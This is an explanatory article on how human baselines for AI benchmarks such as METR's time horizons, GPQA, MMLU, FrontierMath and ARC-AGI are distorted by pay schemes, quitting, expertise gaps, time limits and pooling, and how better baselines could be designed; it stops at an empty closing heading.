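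In an invented example, six contractors attempt a task. Three finish it, in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours. The other three quit after 2 hours to try something else. If they had stayed, they would have finished in 5, 6 and 7.2 hours.

| | What METR would record | If everyone had stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Human success rate | 50% | 100% |
| Task length (geometric mean) | 3 hours | 4.2 hours |

An AI system that succeeds on 60% of its attempts appears to beat the contractors, even though all of them could have done the task. METR would also count the task as taking three hours when it really takes 4.2, so its estimate of the system's time horizon would be too short.

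People who cite METR's data should say which measure they are using, because the low success rate affects the forum post's human-relative time horizon, while the underestimated task lengths affect METR's published horizons. Kwa and colleagues expect the largest errors in length on long tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeeded, and suggest that they may therefore have underestimated the pace of AI progress.

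RE-Bench is an exception. Its tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, and AI systems pass by matching the average human score. If contractors didn't try as hard as they could, the pass mark would be too low and the estimated AI horizons too long. Access to AI tools may have had the opposite effect by raising the human scores.

These few tasks can matter a lot. In a March 2026 note, METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without the tasks whose instructions are public, including the five RE-Bench tasks still in use. The horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. METR also found that almost all of the model's improvement over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench.

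### A task contributor's objections

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticises both the measured times and METR's estimates. The contributor argues that the measured times are probably too short, particularly on hard tasks, because baseliners could drop a task that was going badly and mostly had to stop at eight hours.

The post illustrates the effect of the time limit with two hypothetical tasks. Completion times are spread evenly from 1 to 10 hours on the first task and from 1 to 100 hours on the second. If everyone stops at eight hours, the successful times on both tasks are spread evenly between one and eight hours, with a geometric mean of about four. Without the limit, the geometric means would be about 5 hours for the first task and 38 for the second. The two tasks would look equally long in METR's data, even though 78% of people would finish the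 first within the limit and only 7% would finish the second.

The contributor trusts the estimated times even less. No baseliner completed the contributor's own task, so METR's estimate rested mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported a longer time. The contributor says they were honest but worries that others in the same position might not be. METR's data also lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

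These two biases would make short tasks look shorter than they are and long tasks look longer. AI systems' horizons would then appear to grow faster than they really did as the systems moved from short tasks to long ones. To test this, the contributor repeated METR's analysis using only tasks with measured times. The projected date for month-long tasks hardly changed. METR may have corrected its estimates well, or most of the estimated tasks may have been so hard that no AI system had solved them yet, so errors in their lengths had little effect. The contributor warned that this might not hold for later systems.

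The replies from METR's side were mostly about cost and sample size. One of the paper's authors said METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining and had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. The author wished METR had baselines for every task but did not expect to get them. Contractors and staff spent 2,529 hours on attempts, so $150,000 works out at about $59 an hour. Unless the true cost was much higher, many contractors must have earned less than the advertised $100.

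Another METR researcher was most confident in the paper's claim that horizons were growing exponentially, less confident in its exact doubling time, and least confident in its horizon for any particular model. An error that shortens all tasks by the same proportion would change every horizon but not the doubling time, so early quitting affects the reliability of individual models' horizons more than that of the exponential trend.

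### METR's later notes on failures and noise

METR returned to the failed attempts in a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, which said that its estimates of task length would be longer if it used *survival analysis*. Medical researchers use this technique when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, so that they can include the fact that those patients survived at least until that date. Similarly, if a contractor quits after three hours, the task would have taken that person more than three hours.

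The simplest forms of survival analysis assume that people drop out for reasons unrelated to how much longer they would have needed. METR's pay scheme makes this unlikely, because contractors had most reason to quit when they could see a lot of work remained. An analysis that ignored this would raise the estimates of task length, but probably not by enough.

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis accounted for failed attempts, which raised AI horizons by 28% to 47%, but it did not test for one possible bias. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, those tasks would look shorter than they would be for other baseliners. That could change the doubling time as well as the horizons. ErnestScribbler asks METR for the data needed to check.

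Other choices in the January note also affect the task lengths. Using an ordinary average of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would increase them by about 25%. Timing top engineers, such as staff at AI companies, would reduce them. METR says on its results page that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because contractors lack the background knowledge that someone in the job has.

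In its March note, METR examined a separate problem, random differences between people. It estimated that 80% of individual completion times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, so most people would take between one and nine hours on a task with a true length of three hours. With four successful attempts, the geometric mean would usually be within a factor of about 1.6. Where METR used estimates instead of measured times, 80% of them were within a factor of four.

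Such errors tend to make the horizons of the strongest AI systems too long. Some of the tasks that METR lists as longest really are long, but others are there because a baseliner was slow or an estimate was too high. A system that completes one of the latter gets credit for a longer task than it has done. Ignoring failures has the opposite effect on horizons.

METR estimated the effect of noise in its task lengths by adding more noise in simulations, measuring how far the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. For leading models in general, METR suggests a reduction of about 30% but could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. As a simpler check, METR treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which reduced the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Noise had little effect on the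 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

If both corrections are about right, they nearly offset each other. A 30% reduction for noise followed by a 28% to 47% increase for failed attempts would change a 12-hour horizon to between 10.8 and 12.3 hours. The two figures come from separate analyses with different assumptions, so the match may be a coincidence. METR's March note lists failed attempts among the factors METR had not yet modelled.

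Neither correction fixes the human success rate. Correcting for random noise in task lengths might move the 1.5-hour human horizon somewhat, but we still wouldn't know how the people who quit would have done if they had kept working.

### More tasks without measured times

METR has relied more on estimates as its tasks have become longer. In the original paper, 21 of 169 tasks (about 12%) had no human baseline. In the enlarged 2026 suite, Nguyen and Fithian report, 29% of the 228 tasks used an expert's estimate. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with measured times fell from 6 to 5. According to the January note, Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a consistent error in the lengths of long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The HCAST contributor had given a similar warning.

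Cost is one reason for the shift. Rein said in the AXRP interview that long tasks need people with more specialised skills, who charge more and fail more often. At $100 an hour, one attempt at a month-long task of 167 hours would cost $16,700 before bonuses. Four attempts would cost $66,800 and might still not produce a single completion time.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 capability update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, along with more open-ended ones. Using estimates removes contractors' incentive to quit, but someone then has to judge how long a capable person would take.

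The update also compares AI models directly with people at scoring philosophical arguments, and the models did worse. If the human participants hurried, the models are further behind than they appear.

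## Low effort told apart from low skill and poor conditions

METR's pay scheme gave contractors a reason to quit, but people can also score badly while trying hard. They may not know the subject, or the evaluator may have given them ten minutes for an hour's work. A larger bonus would raise the scores of able people who gave up, but an evaluator who hired people without the necessary knowledge needs to hire different people.

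### Seven causes of a low score

| Cause | What happens | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | Able people hurry, guess or quit because trying harder isn't worth it to them | The same people score higher when only their pay changes |
| Wrong people | Baseliners lack knowledge or skill that the intended reference group has | They work for a long time and still fail, while specialists succeed under the same conditions |
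| Missing context | Baseliners have the general skill but don't know this particular codebase, client or company | Insiders are much faster, and newcomers catch up as they settle in |
| Too little time | The limit cuts off attempts that were going well | Many attempts end at the limit, and extra time raises scores |
| Worse tools | The AI system has software or information that people lack | The same people score higher once they have the tools |
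| Unclear instructions | People solve a different problem from the one the evaluator scores | Careful people give the same "wrong" answer or get stuck at the same step |
| Combining scores | The summary figure misrepresents how individuals did | Recalculating from the same individual results changes the figure |

Several causes can act at once. A programmer who doesn't know the codebase works more slowly, so she is more likely to run out of time and has more reason to quit.

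In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, how the evaluators recruited them, and how their test differed from the AI's. Readers can use these details to spot whether the people were the wrong reference group or had worse tools than the AI. To detect low effort, readers also need to know how people behaved during the test.

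### Signs of low effort

Quit times are most useful when compared with the completion times of people who succeeded. If successful people take two to four hours, someone who quits after 20 minutes has hardly tested their ability, while someone who quits after six hours was probably held back by more than low motivation. Quitting early doesn't always mean low effort, though, because an experienced person may see right away that a task is beyond them.

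*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) shows how to limit the uncertainty that quitting creates. The study tested 1,729 online workers on ARC, a set of puzzles in which people work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Each worker received $10 for five puzzles, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly chosen one of the five and described their solution adequately. Solving one more puzzle therefore added about 20 cents to their expected pay.

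On the harder of two puzzle sets, 242 of 946 workers left before finishing, and the average success rate was 64.2%. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average would have been 55.9% if the people who left had failed all their remaining puzzles, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. Quitting could therefore have lowered the average by at most about five percentage points. The calculation does not account for people who stayed but barely tried.

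The participants who stayed do not seem to have rushed. They spent an average of 6 minutes 39 seconds per attempt on the harder set and 4 minutes 19 seconds on the easier one, but solved fewer of the harder puzzles. If they had stopped trying when the puzzles got difficult, they would probably have spent less time on them.

Very fast answers are a clearer warning of low effort. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs about 25 seconds for a 100-word question, so a person who answers in five seconds has not read it. Low effort is the likely explanation if a person's fast answers are no better than guesses but their slower ones are much better. On unsupervised online tests, a very fast correct answer may have come from a chatbot.

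Recordings can reveal problems that timing data misses. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a later benchmark of simple games in which players receive no instructions and must work out the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation tested every game on ten members of the public. When too few people finished a game, the game's developers looked for levels where many players dropped out and watched replays to see where they got stuck. If several people stop at the same point, the game may be unclear. If they stop at different points after little activity, low effort is more likely.

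The most direct test is to pay the same people more. An evaluator could give each person two equally hard sets of tasks, with a large bonus on one and none on the other, and randomise which comes first so that practice isn't mistaken for an effect of pay. Practice may matter little on varied quiz questions. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), participants saw the correct answer after every question, and their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. People would probably learn much more on programming tasks that share a codebase.

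If scores rose under this design, that would be good evidence of a weak baseline, but if they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the larger bonus might still have been too small to make participants try harder.

### Missing context in METR's own code

Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's code, and low effort was not the main reason. Kwa and colleagues had times from both groups for four issues. The simplest, which required short comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. The most difficult took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113.

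The contractors worked for more than an hour on each issue, and maintainers judged three of the four solutions acceptable, one of them with small blemishes. Kwa and colleagues attribute the contractors' slowness to unfamiliarity with the tools and techniques that the code relied on. Contractors often didn't know these, and asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (DVC is a program for tracking data files). Low effort alone could explain the 88-minute gap on the simplest issue only if the contractor was idle for almost the whole session.

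Some of this was a lack of general knowledge rather than context. Another contractor needed a reminder of what bootstrapping is, which any statistician could have explained. METR could separate the two by giving the same contractors more issues from the same code and seeing how quickly the gap narrows.

Context also affected how well people judged the work. When different maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors.

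### Knowledge that effort did not replace

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted questions that able people from other fields could not answer by searching the web. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, experts with doctorates in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, while highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with more than 30 minutes and unrestricted web access.

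The questions have four options, so blind guessing would average 25%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, then:

share of answers known = (score − 25%) ÷ 75%

By this rough measure, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts 53%. The non-experts had time and tools, so they could have done better if they had lacked only effort. This matches what Enke and colleagues found in Nairobi, where students worked longer for a large bonus but hardly improved.

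The paid non-experts scored about 22% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially difficult questions. The selection favoured questions that non-experts had got wrong, which lowered their score regardless of effort, so a score below the guessing rate doesn't show that they didn't try. Their 34% on the full set is a better measure of what they could do.

AI systems have since passed both groups. In December 2025 tests published in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 93% on Diamond, compared with an expert baseline of 69.7%.

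### A low score from crowd workers

Online crowd workers scored 34.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from school level to professional exams. The GPQA non-experts scored almost the same, but the MMLU score is weaker evidence of a lack of knowledge, because another group without specialist training did much better.

Bowman and colleagues hired five people through a data-labelling company to answer 100 MMLU questions without web search. The company paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for accuracy. Four of the five averaged 57%. By the same rough correction for guessing, they knew 43% of the answers, compared with 13% for the crowd workers. Bowman and colleagues say that all of them made a serious effort and that each sent several pages of questions and comments.

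The difference suggests that the crowd workers' score was a weak baseline, but doesn't prove it. The second group may have been better educated, and they had also answered another 100 questions with an AI assistant beforehand. The benchmark's maintainers had by then fixed some formatting errors that Bowman and colleagues found in early trials, and the crowd workers may have seen the faulty versions.

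The fifth person scored 84%. Bowman and colleagues excluded this score because they wanted to study people who knew less than the AI model, which was reasonable for their purpose. But a human baseline should include it, which raises the average from 57% to about 63%.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced MMLU, estimates expert accuracy at 89.8% without having tested a group of experts. The estimate is based on 95th-percentile scores on real exams, such as 87% for US medical licensing, and on educated guesses where no such data existed. Few people, if any, could reach the 95th percentile in medicine, law and physics at once, so the figure describes a hypothetical panel of top specialists, each answering questions in their own field. The 55-point gap between crowd workers and experts therefore reflects differences in knowledge, possibly in effort,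 and in how the researchers obtained the two numbers.

### Time and tools

Bowman and colleagues also ran a reading test that deliberately gave people too little time. Participants had five minutes per question to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Four of the five participants averaged 49%, compared with a published figure of 93.5% for people without a time limit. In earlier research with a 45-second limit, people failed to answer such questions reliably even with strong incentives, since motivation does little to help someone who cannot read the story in time.

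The remaining participant scored 89%, apparently because they were unusually good at speed-reading. A time limit can therefore change which skill a test measures.

When the same participants worked with an AI assistant, their average rose from 49% to 77% on the reading test and from 57% to 75% on MMLU. They answered different samples of questions in the two conditions, but their pay was the same, so better tools most likely explain the improvement. If an AI system can search or run code and the baseliners cannot, a gap of this size may have nothing to do with the baseliners' effort.

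### A mathematics contest with gaps in expertise

FrontierMath is a benchmark of 300 mathematics questions, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to problems that even Fields Medallists find difficult. To get a human baseline, Epoch AI held a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025. About 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams of four or five. The teams had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could write code and use the internet, but not generative AI.

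Each team solved three to six of the problems (13% to 26%), and the average was 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five (22%). Together, the teams solved eight different problems, for a pooled score of 35%.

Winning teams earned $1,000, $800 and $400, and other participants received $150 each. If team members had to share the prizes, each member of the third-place team would have earned only $80 to $100, less than participants on losing teams. For 4.5 hours of work, $150 is $33 an hour, which is modest for people with doctorates. But the participants had chosen to enter a contest in their own subject, and the scores were close enough that most teams could have hoped for a prize. Low effort is possible, but other explanations have more support.

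Sixteen problems came from four advanced fields, and none of the eight teams had experts in all four, so Epoch AI concludes that the 19% is probably a slight underestimate of what fully staffed teams would score. Time may also have limited the results. A team that worked on one problem at a time had about 12 minutes for each, while participants who answered a survey said they had spent around 40 minutes on their favourite problem. Epoch AI thinks longer sessions could have raised human scores substantially.

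The contest also scored problems slightly differently from the baseline, which counts every problem equally. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem, and an extra point for each field in which they solved anything. A team trying to win might have skipped an easier problem to attempt an advanced one, which could lower its percentage even if everyone worked hard.

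Epoch AI thought the best figure for the contest was between 20% and 30%. It also reweighted the results to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty, which gave 30% for the average team and 52% for the pooled score. The same adjustment predicted 37% for o4-mini, which scored only 19% on the full benchmark, so the adjusted human figures are doubtful too.

### One hundred per cent or about half

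ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the ARC puzzles. Its public leaderboard lists a human panel at 100%, although no individual is known to have scored that. The figure comes from Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), who tested 407 people in a conference room for *ARC-AGI-2* and kept a task only if at least two of them had solved all or part of it within two tries.

| Human figure | What it measures |
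|---|---|
| 100% | Share of the final tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Success rate of attempts, by task |
| 62% | Success rate of all 13,405 attempts, including those on tasks the researchers later rejected |
| About 53% or lower | Estimated average on the 120 tasks used for the AI leaderboard |

The last estimate comes from a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. On average, about 4.8 people solved each leaderboard task. The post's author assumed that nine or ten people had tried each one, which gives an average success rate of 53% or 48%. But Chollet and colleagues report that two to ten people tried each task. If fewer than nine typically tried the leaderboard tasks, the true average is higher.

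Effort may explain part of the gap between the average and 100%. Participants earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each task they solved. According to the post, a fixed session rewards people for skipping hard tasks. Based on Chollet and colleagues' totals, an average session produced about 16 solved grids, or 12 tasks, which is roughly one $5 bonus every seven or eight minutes. At that rate, someone who needed ten more minutes on a task would have earned more by moving on, even if they were certain to solve it.

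Most participants went through the tasks in order, and some returned to ones they had failed to solve. Chollet and colleagues counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so skipping a puzzle after a brief look lowered the success rate. Counting the failures that lasted less than, say, 30 seconds would show how much this mattered.

The post suggests that some puzzles may have more than one reasonable answer, so people could fail them through bad luck. The researchers have released the data from the human tests, so others could check this. If most people who failed a puzzle submitted the same alternative grid, the puzzle was probably ambiguous. Many different wrong grids would suggest that people found the puzzle hard or didn't try for long.

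Whether models were ahead of humans used to depend on which human figure was chosen. GPT-5.2's score of 53% matched the post's estimate for the average person but was 47 points below the listed panel's 100%. Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, above every figure in the table except the panel's.

### Twelve accountants

In October 2026, the company Mercor published a comparison of AI models with 12 accountants. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes the accountants as junior, although they were all licensed and had about five and a half years of experience on average. They worked on four simulated month-end closes, which involved finding the right numbers in a company's files, doing the calculations and producing a table. They scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

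Most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, so they don't look like quick guesses. The task writers had expected scores of about 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one. The participants' 37% is better than expected for juniors but disappointing for mid-level accountants, and someone with five and a half years of experience could count as either.

Conditions and scoring probably explain much of the result. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and no background knowledge of the company. The task writers had originally designed the tasks to defeat AI models and had included details that were easy to miss. Errors also led to further errors. If ten figures in a table depend on the same adjustment, an accountant who overlooks it gets all ten wrong. As a result, scores ranged from zero to about 90%.

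Pay is harder to assess. Barton puts the cost of the accountants' work at $10.35 per scoring criterion met, compared with 21 cents for Claude Opus 5. The human figure is based on the median wage of a US accountant, so it estimates what their time would cost an employer. It doesn't show what Mercor paid them or whether they earned more for accurate work.

Mercor also has a commercial interest in such comparisons because it supplies expert labour. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's job adverts offered finance experts up to $150 an hour, and that the company claimed to pay experts about $2 million a day. Barton argues that some benchmark tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, work that Mercor can provide.

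Even with better pay, these accountants could not have outscored a model that makes no mistakes. But better pay could have changed when AI appeared to overtake them, since according to Barton the best models were still below the 37% average 18 months earlier.

### Baselines set too high

A human baseline can also be too high for the group it claims to represent. The most common reason is *pooling*, in which evaluators count a task as solved if anyone in a group solved it. If *n* people each have a chance *p* of solving a task, and their results are independent, then:

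pooled success rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If eight teams each solved 19% of problems independently, together they would be expected to solve 81%. The actual pooled score in the FrontierMath contest was 35%, because the teams tended to solve the same problems. Pooling raises the score more when people fail on different tasks. LeGris and colleagues' workers averaged 64% on the harder ARC puzzles, but 98.8% of those puzzles were solved by at least one of the about ten people who tried each.

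Pooling gives people several chances at a task. Epoch AI made this point about its own contest, where the pooled score counted the best of eight human teams and o4-mini had one try per problem. A fairer comparison would give the AI eight tries too. On multiple-choice tests, pooling is almost meaningless, because if ten people guess at random on a question with four options, at least one will be right 94% of the time.

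Pooling also requires an answer key to pick out the correct answer, whereas a group can vote without one. Bowman and colleagues combined the answers of their four MMLU participants, giving more weight to confident ones, and got 66% correct, compared with 57% for the average individual. That is a legitimate group score, as is the median of several expert forecasters' predictions, but a typical individual would do worse.

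Pooled figures are reasonable evidence that a task is solvable. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who attempted the private tasks of the original ARC benchmark scored 97% and 98% separately and 100% together. Pooling changed little because each was already close to perfect. ARC-AGI-2's requirement that two people solve each task is much easier to meet by luck. If only one person in nine could solve a certain puzzle, a group of nine would still include at least two solvers about a quarter of the time.

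Removing tasks that people failed has a similar effect. METR's employees got almost all of the very short SWAA tasks right, partly because Kwa and colleagues had dropped five tasks that more than one employee failed. The remaining tasks are probably clearer.

Evaluators can also raise a baseline by excluding weak participants. This is justified if those people never tried, as with workers who fail an attention check. But excluding people for low scores also removes those who tried and could not do the task. *ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of moves an AI system needs with the number needed by the median person among those who completed the level. If only four of the ten testers complete a level, the six who failed are left out, and an AI system has to match the third-best tester's efficiency to get full marks.

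## What a stronger baseline requires

A human baseline can be too low or too high, so evaluators need to decide what level of human performance they want to measure. Some want the best that people can do, because evaluators also try to get the best performance from AI systems. Others want ordinary paid work, including the effects of boredom, because that is what AI would replace.

### Best performance or ordinary work

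Work psychologists have long distinguished typical from maximum performance. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance* (2013) gives the definitions that Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli proposed in 1988. People show *typical performance* when they don't know they are being assessed, haven't been told to do their very best, and are assessed over a long period. They show *maximum performance* when they know they are being assessed, have been told to try hard, and face a test short enough to keep up the effort.

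Test conditions affect how hard people work. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, gave 138 people an internet search task and found that effort rose significantly under maximum-performance conditions. People who do well in a short test also don't always do well day to day. *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.42 between the two, so each explains only about 18% of the variance in the other.

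Contractors in METR's baselines have reason to try hard, because they know that METR is recording them and wants them to work fast. But a task can last eight hours, which is long enough for anyone's attention to slip.

The argument for measuring people's best performance is fairness. If a developer gives a model better software, more computing time and five attempts, while the people make one half-hearted attempt, the result partly reflects how much effort the evaluator put into each side. Calling an AI "superhuman" also implies that people could not match it if they tried. But human performance has no obvious ceiling. More money, time or preparation might always improve it a little. Working in a team might too, as forecasters often find. Evaluators therefore have to choose a budget for the people, as they do for the AI, and state both.

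The argument for measuring ordinary work is that an employer deciding whether to use an AI would compare it with employees as they normally perform. An accountant who finds month-end closes tedious in a study also finds them tedious on the job, so a baseline that removes the tedium would overstate what an AI has to beat. But a poorly motivated baseliner is a bad stand-in for an ordinary employee, because a baseliner can drop a difficult task and start a better-paid one, while an employee who drops a task has to explain why and may lose the job if it keeps happening. To measure ordinary work, evaluators would have to observe people in their own jobs for weeks, on tasks that differ from person to person and are hard to score consistently.

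| Question | People to measure | AI setup to compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Is the AI better than capable people can be? | Skilled people with strong reasons to succeed | The best prompts and tools available |
| Would an employer get better work from the AI? | Employees doing their normal jobs | The product the employer would actually use |
| Is the AI more capable than a determined attacker? | People with the attacker's likely skills, time and motivation | The AI as the attacker could use it, with safeguards off if they could get round them |

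Some people prefer to work with the existing human data. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum discussion of the human-relative time horizon, includes a defence of METR's weak baselines. METR usually reports horizons at a 50% or 80% success rate, but neither threshold has a known connection to how often people succeed. METR's fitted human curve implies that people succeed about 3% of the time on month-long tasks, so the post's author asks why a "human-level" AI should need 50%.

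This is a good reason to measure people, but the 3% is unreliable. It comes from extending the curve far beyond the tasks that people attempted, and the curve includes results from contractors who had a financial reason to quit. The author also wants baseliners with better incentives.

### Pay that makes staying worthwhile

An evaluator who wants people's best work has to pay more than they could earn elsewhere. A single rate for everyone tends to deter the strongest candidates, who have the best alternatives. At $100 an hour, an evaluator might attract programmers who usually earn $70 but not specialists who charge $200.

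In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. One interviewee studying legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Higher pay solves this problem but attracts people who exaggerate their skills, so evaluators need to spend more on screening.

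A success bonus should grow with the difficulty of the task as well as its length. METR's bonus of $50 per average hour accounts only for length. One that accounts for both would be:

success bonus = target bonus per hour × expected hours ÷ chance of success

If an evaluator wants the bonus to be worth an average of $50 an hour, the bonus for an eight-hour task should be $500 when 80% of suitable people can solve it and $2,000 when only 20% can. Under METR's formula, the bonus would be $400 in both cases, which is worth an average of $40 an hour on the easier task and $10 an hour on the harder one.

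The evaluator would need a pilot to estimate the chance of success. People can also infer from a $2,000 bonus that a task is hard, which the AI system isn't told. Sorting tasks into two or three broad bonus levels would reveal less about each task's difficulty.

Even a good bonus may not keep people on a hard task if they can switch to an easier one. In the earlier example, a stuck programmer on METR's advertised rates would earn $160 an hour by switching and $115 by staying. To make staying equally attractive, METR would have to raise her success bonus from $200 to $800. It would be cheaper to give her one task at a time and start the next only when the hours reserved for the current one have passed. Quitting would then cost her $100 an hour.

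METR's rule of splitting the speed bonus when nobody succeeds also rewards failure. If the bonus is $800 and all four participants fail, each gets $200, including anyone who left after 20 minutes. Limiting the payment to people who used most of their allotted time would fix this.

Keeping people on hard tasks has a cost, because some will never succeed. A person who lacks the necessary knowledge might spend another six hours on the task and collect $600. Evaluators could let people stop early if they explain to a supervisor why they can't continue, but the evaluators would then have to pay for supervisors.

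Speed bonuses lower the success rate, so they make sense only when the evaluator wants to measure speed, as METR does. Measuring both speed and success rate properly takes two groups with different pay schemes, which roughly doubles the cost.

### Rules that participants understand

People can respond to an incentive only if they understand it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can't call a decision flawed unless participants had enough information to work out the best one, including how it would be scored. Of the 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions they examined, 39 drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, but only 10 of those gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment. The information missing from the other 29 was not always about scoring.

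Unclear rules can change a baseline substantially. Suppose two people each know the answers to 50 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. One assumes that wrong answers lose marks, leaves the rest blank and scores 50%. The other guesses the rest and averages 62.5%. A short quiz on the rules before the test would catch these misunderstandings, though it takes paid time and might exclude people who would have done well.

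Hullman and colleagues also recommend paying people by the same rule that researchers use to analyse the results. Forecasting shows why. Researchers often judge probability forecasts by the *Brier score*, the average squared error, where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening, and is right about that, but the evaluator pays according to the plain distance between forecast and outcome:

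pay = $100 × (1 − distance from the outcome)

An honest forecast of 70% earns $58 on average, while a forecast of 100% earns $70. A forecaster who maximises pay will therefore say 100%, which worsens their expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30. A well-informed person would then look like a poor forecaster in the analysis.

The Brier score does not have this problem because it is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that people do best under it by reporting what they believe. Hullman and colleagues allow one exception to their advice, saying that researchers who pay people for their beliefs under one proper rule can safely analyse the answers under another.

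If evaluators pay people only for complete solutions, to match how the analysis scores them, someone who has solved most of a programming task but can't finish it has little reason to continue. Paying for partial progress would keep that person working, but it would also reward people who collect easy marks and leave the hard part. Evaluators who pay for partial progress should therefore score the AI's partial progress too.

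### Practice, time and tools

Baseliners often lose time learning how a test works. A few practice tasks would reduce that loss, as long as they don't reveal answers to the real ones. At $100 an hour, two hours of practice for 150 people would cost $30,000. Practice also changes the reference group, because people who have practised for ten hours no longer represent newcomers to that kind of work.

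Evaluators can set time limits by piloting the test on people similar to the baseline participants. In the fictional example from McCaslin and colleagues, the evaluators choose an eight-hour limit after trying the test on three experts who do not take part in the baseline. They give one participant an extra hour after a technical fault. They also ask all 15 participants how hard they tried, and 14 rate their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher.

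The pay in this example is generous, but the bonus is a weak incentive. Experts earn $200 an hour, plus $50 for scoring above 60%, $100 for above 70% or $200 for above 80%. Someone who expects to score 62% would gain only $50, or 15 minutes' pay, by getting past 70%. The hourly rate gives experts a reason to take part, but their motivation to answer a few more questions correctly would have to come mostly from interest or pride.

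Equal tools are harder to define than equal time. METR generally gives people and AI agents the same tools, but a bare command line may suit an AI agent but slow down a programmer who is used to a particular editor. Letting people bring their own software would be fairer, but evaluators would have to check that none of the software solves the task by itself. People's completion times would also depend more on how good their setups were.

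### Undisclosed use of AI

Participants who secretly use AI can make a human baseline too high. If one in five participants copies answers from a model that scores 90%, and the rest average 50%, the measured baseline is 58%.

One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be a bigger problem in uplift studies than in drug trials, because people who aren't given an experimental drug usually can't get it, while anyone with internet access can use a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues add that people with little reason to do well also have less reason to cheat. Bonuses that discourage low effort can therefore encourage hidden AI use.

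Bonuses for independent effort may help, but only if evaluators can see whether people used AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that studies of AI-assisted decisions usually pay for accuracy alone, so people earn the same whether they solve a problem or accept the AI's answer. The researchers tested a scheme that roughly doubles the reward for independent effort where human judgment is most useful.

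The interviewees suggested using restricted laptops, blocking AI websites on the network, monitoring participants and removing those who break the rules. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, so that participants could admit to using AI without penalty and researchers could exclude their data. An amnesty is most likely to work if participants who admit to using AI keep their full pay, including any bonus, so the evaluator will pay for some data it discards.

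Discarding results from participants who used AI can also bias the baseline. If people turn to AI mainly when they are stuck, excluding them leaves too many people who found the tasks easy. Evaluators could report two scores, one that leaves out the AI-assisted attempts and one that counts them as failures.

### Why people failed

Evaluators should record the reason for each failure while the participant still remembers it. The person may have submitted a wrong answer, run out of time, lacked knowledge, lost interest, had a technical problem or broken a rule. Analysts could then count only the failures that reflect ability. With better records, METR could have used some of the failed attempts it left out when estimating task lengths.

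People don't always give the real reason. Saying a task was too hard is less embarrassing than admitting to boredom, and if some explanations earn a bonus, people will tend to give those. Screen recordings help, but reviewing them takes time.

A more direct test is to offer a much larger bonus to some of the people who quit if they return. Suppose 20 people quit and the evaluator makes this offer to ten of them at random. If six of the ten then solve the task, and none of the other ten would have continued, low effort was a major reason for quitting. The offer has to be a surprise, because people who expect it have a reason to quit. The test would therefore probably work only once with each group.

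### What researchers report

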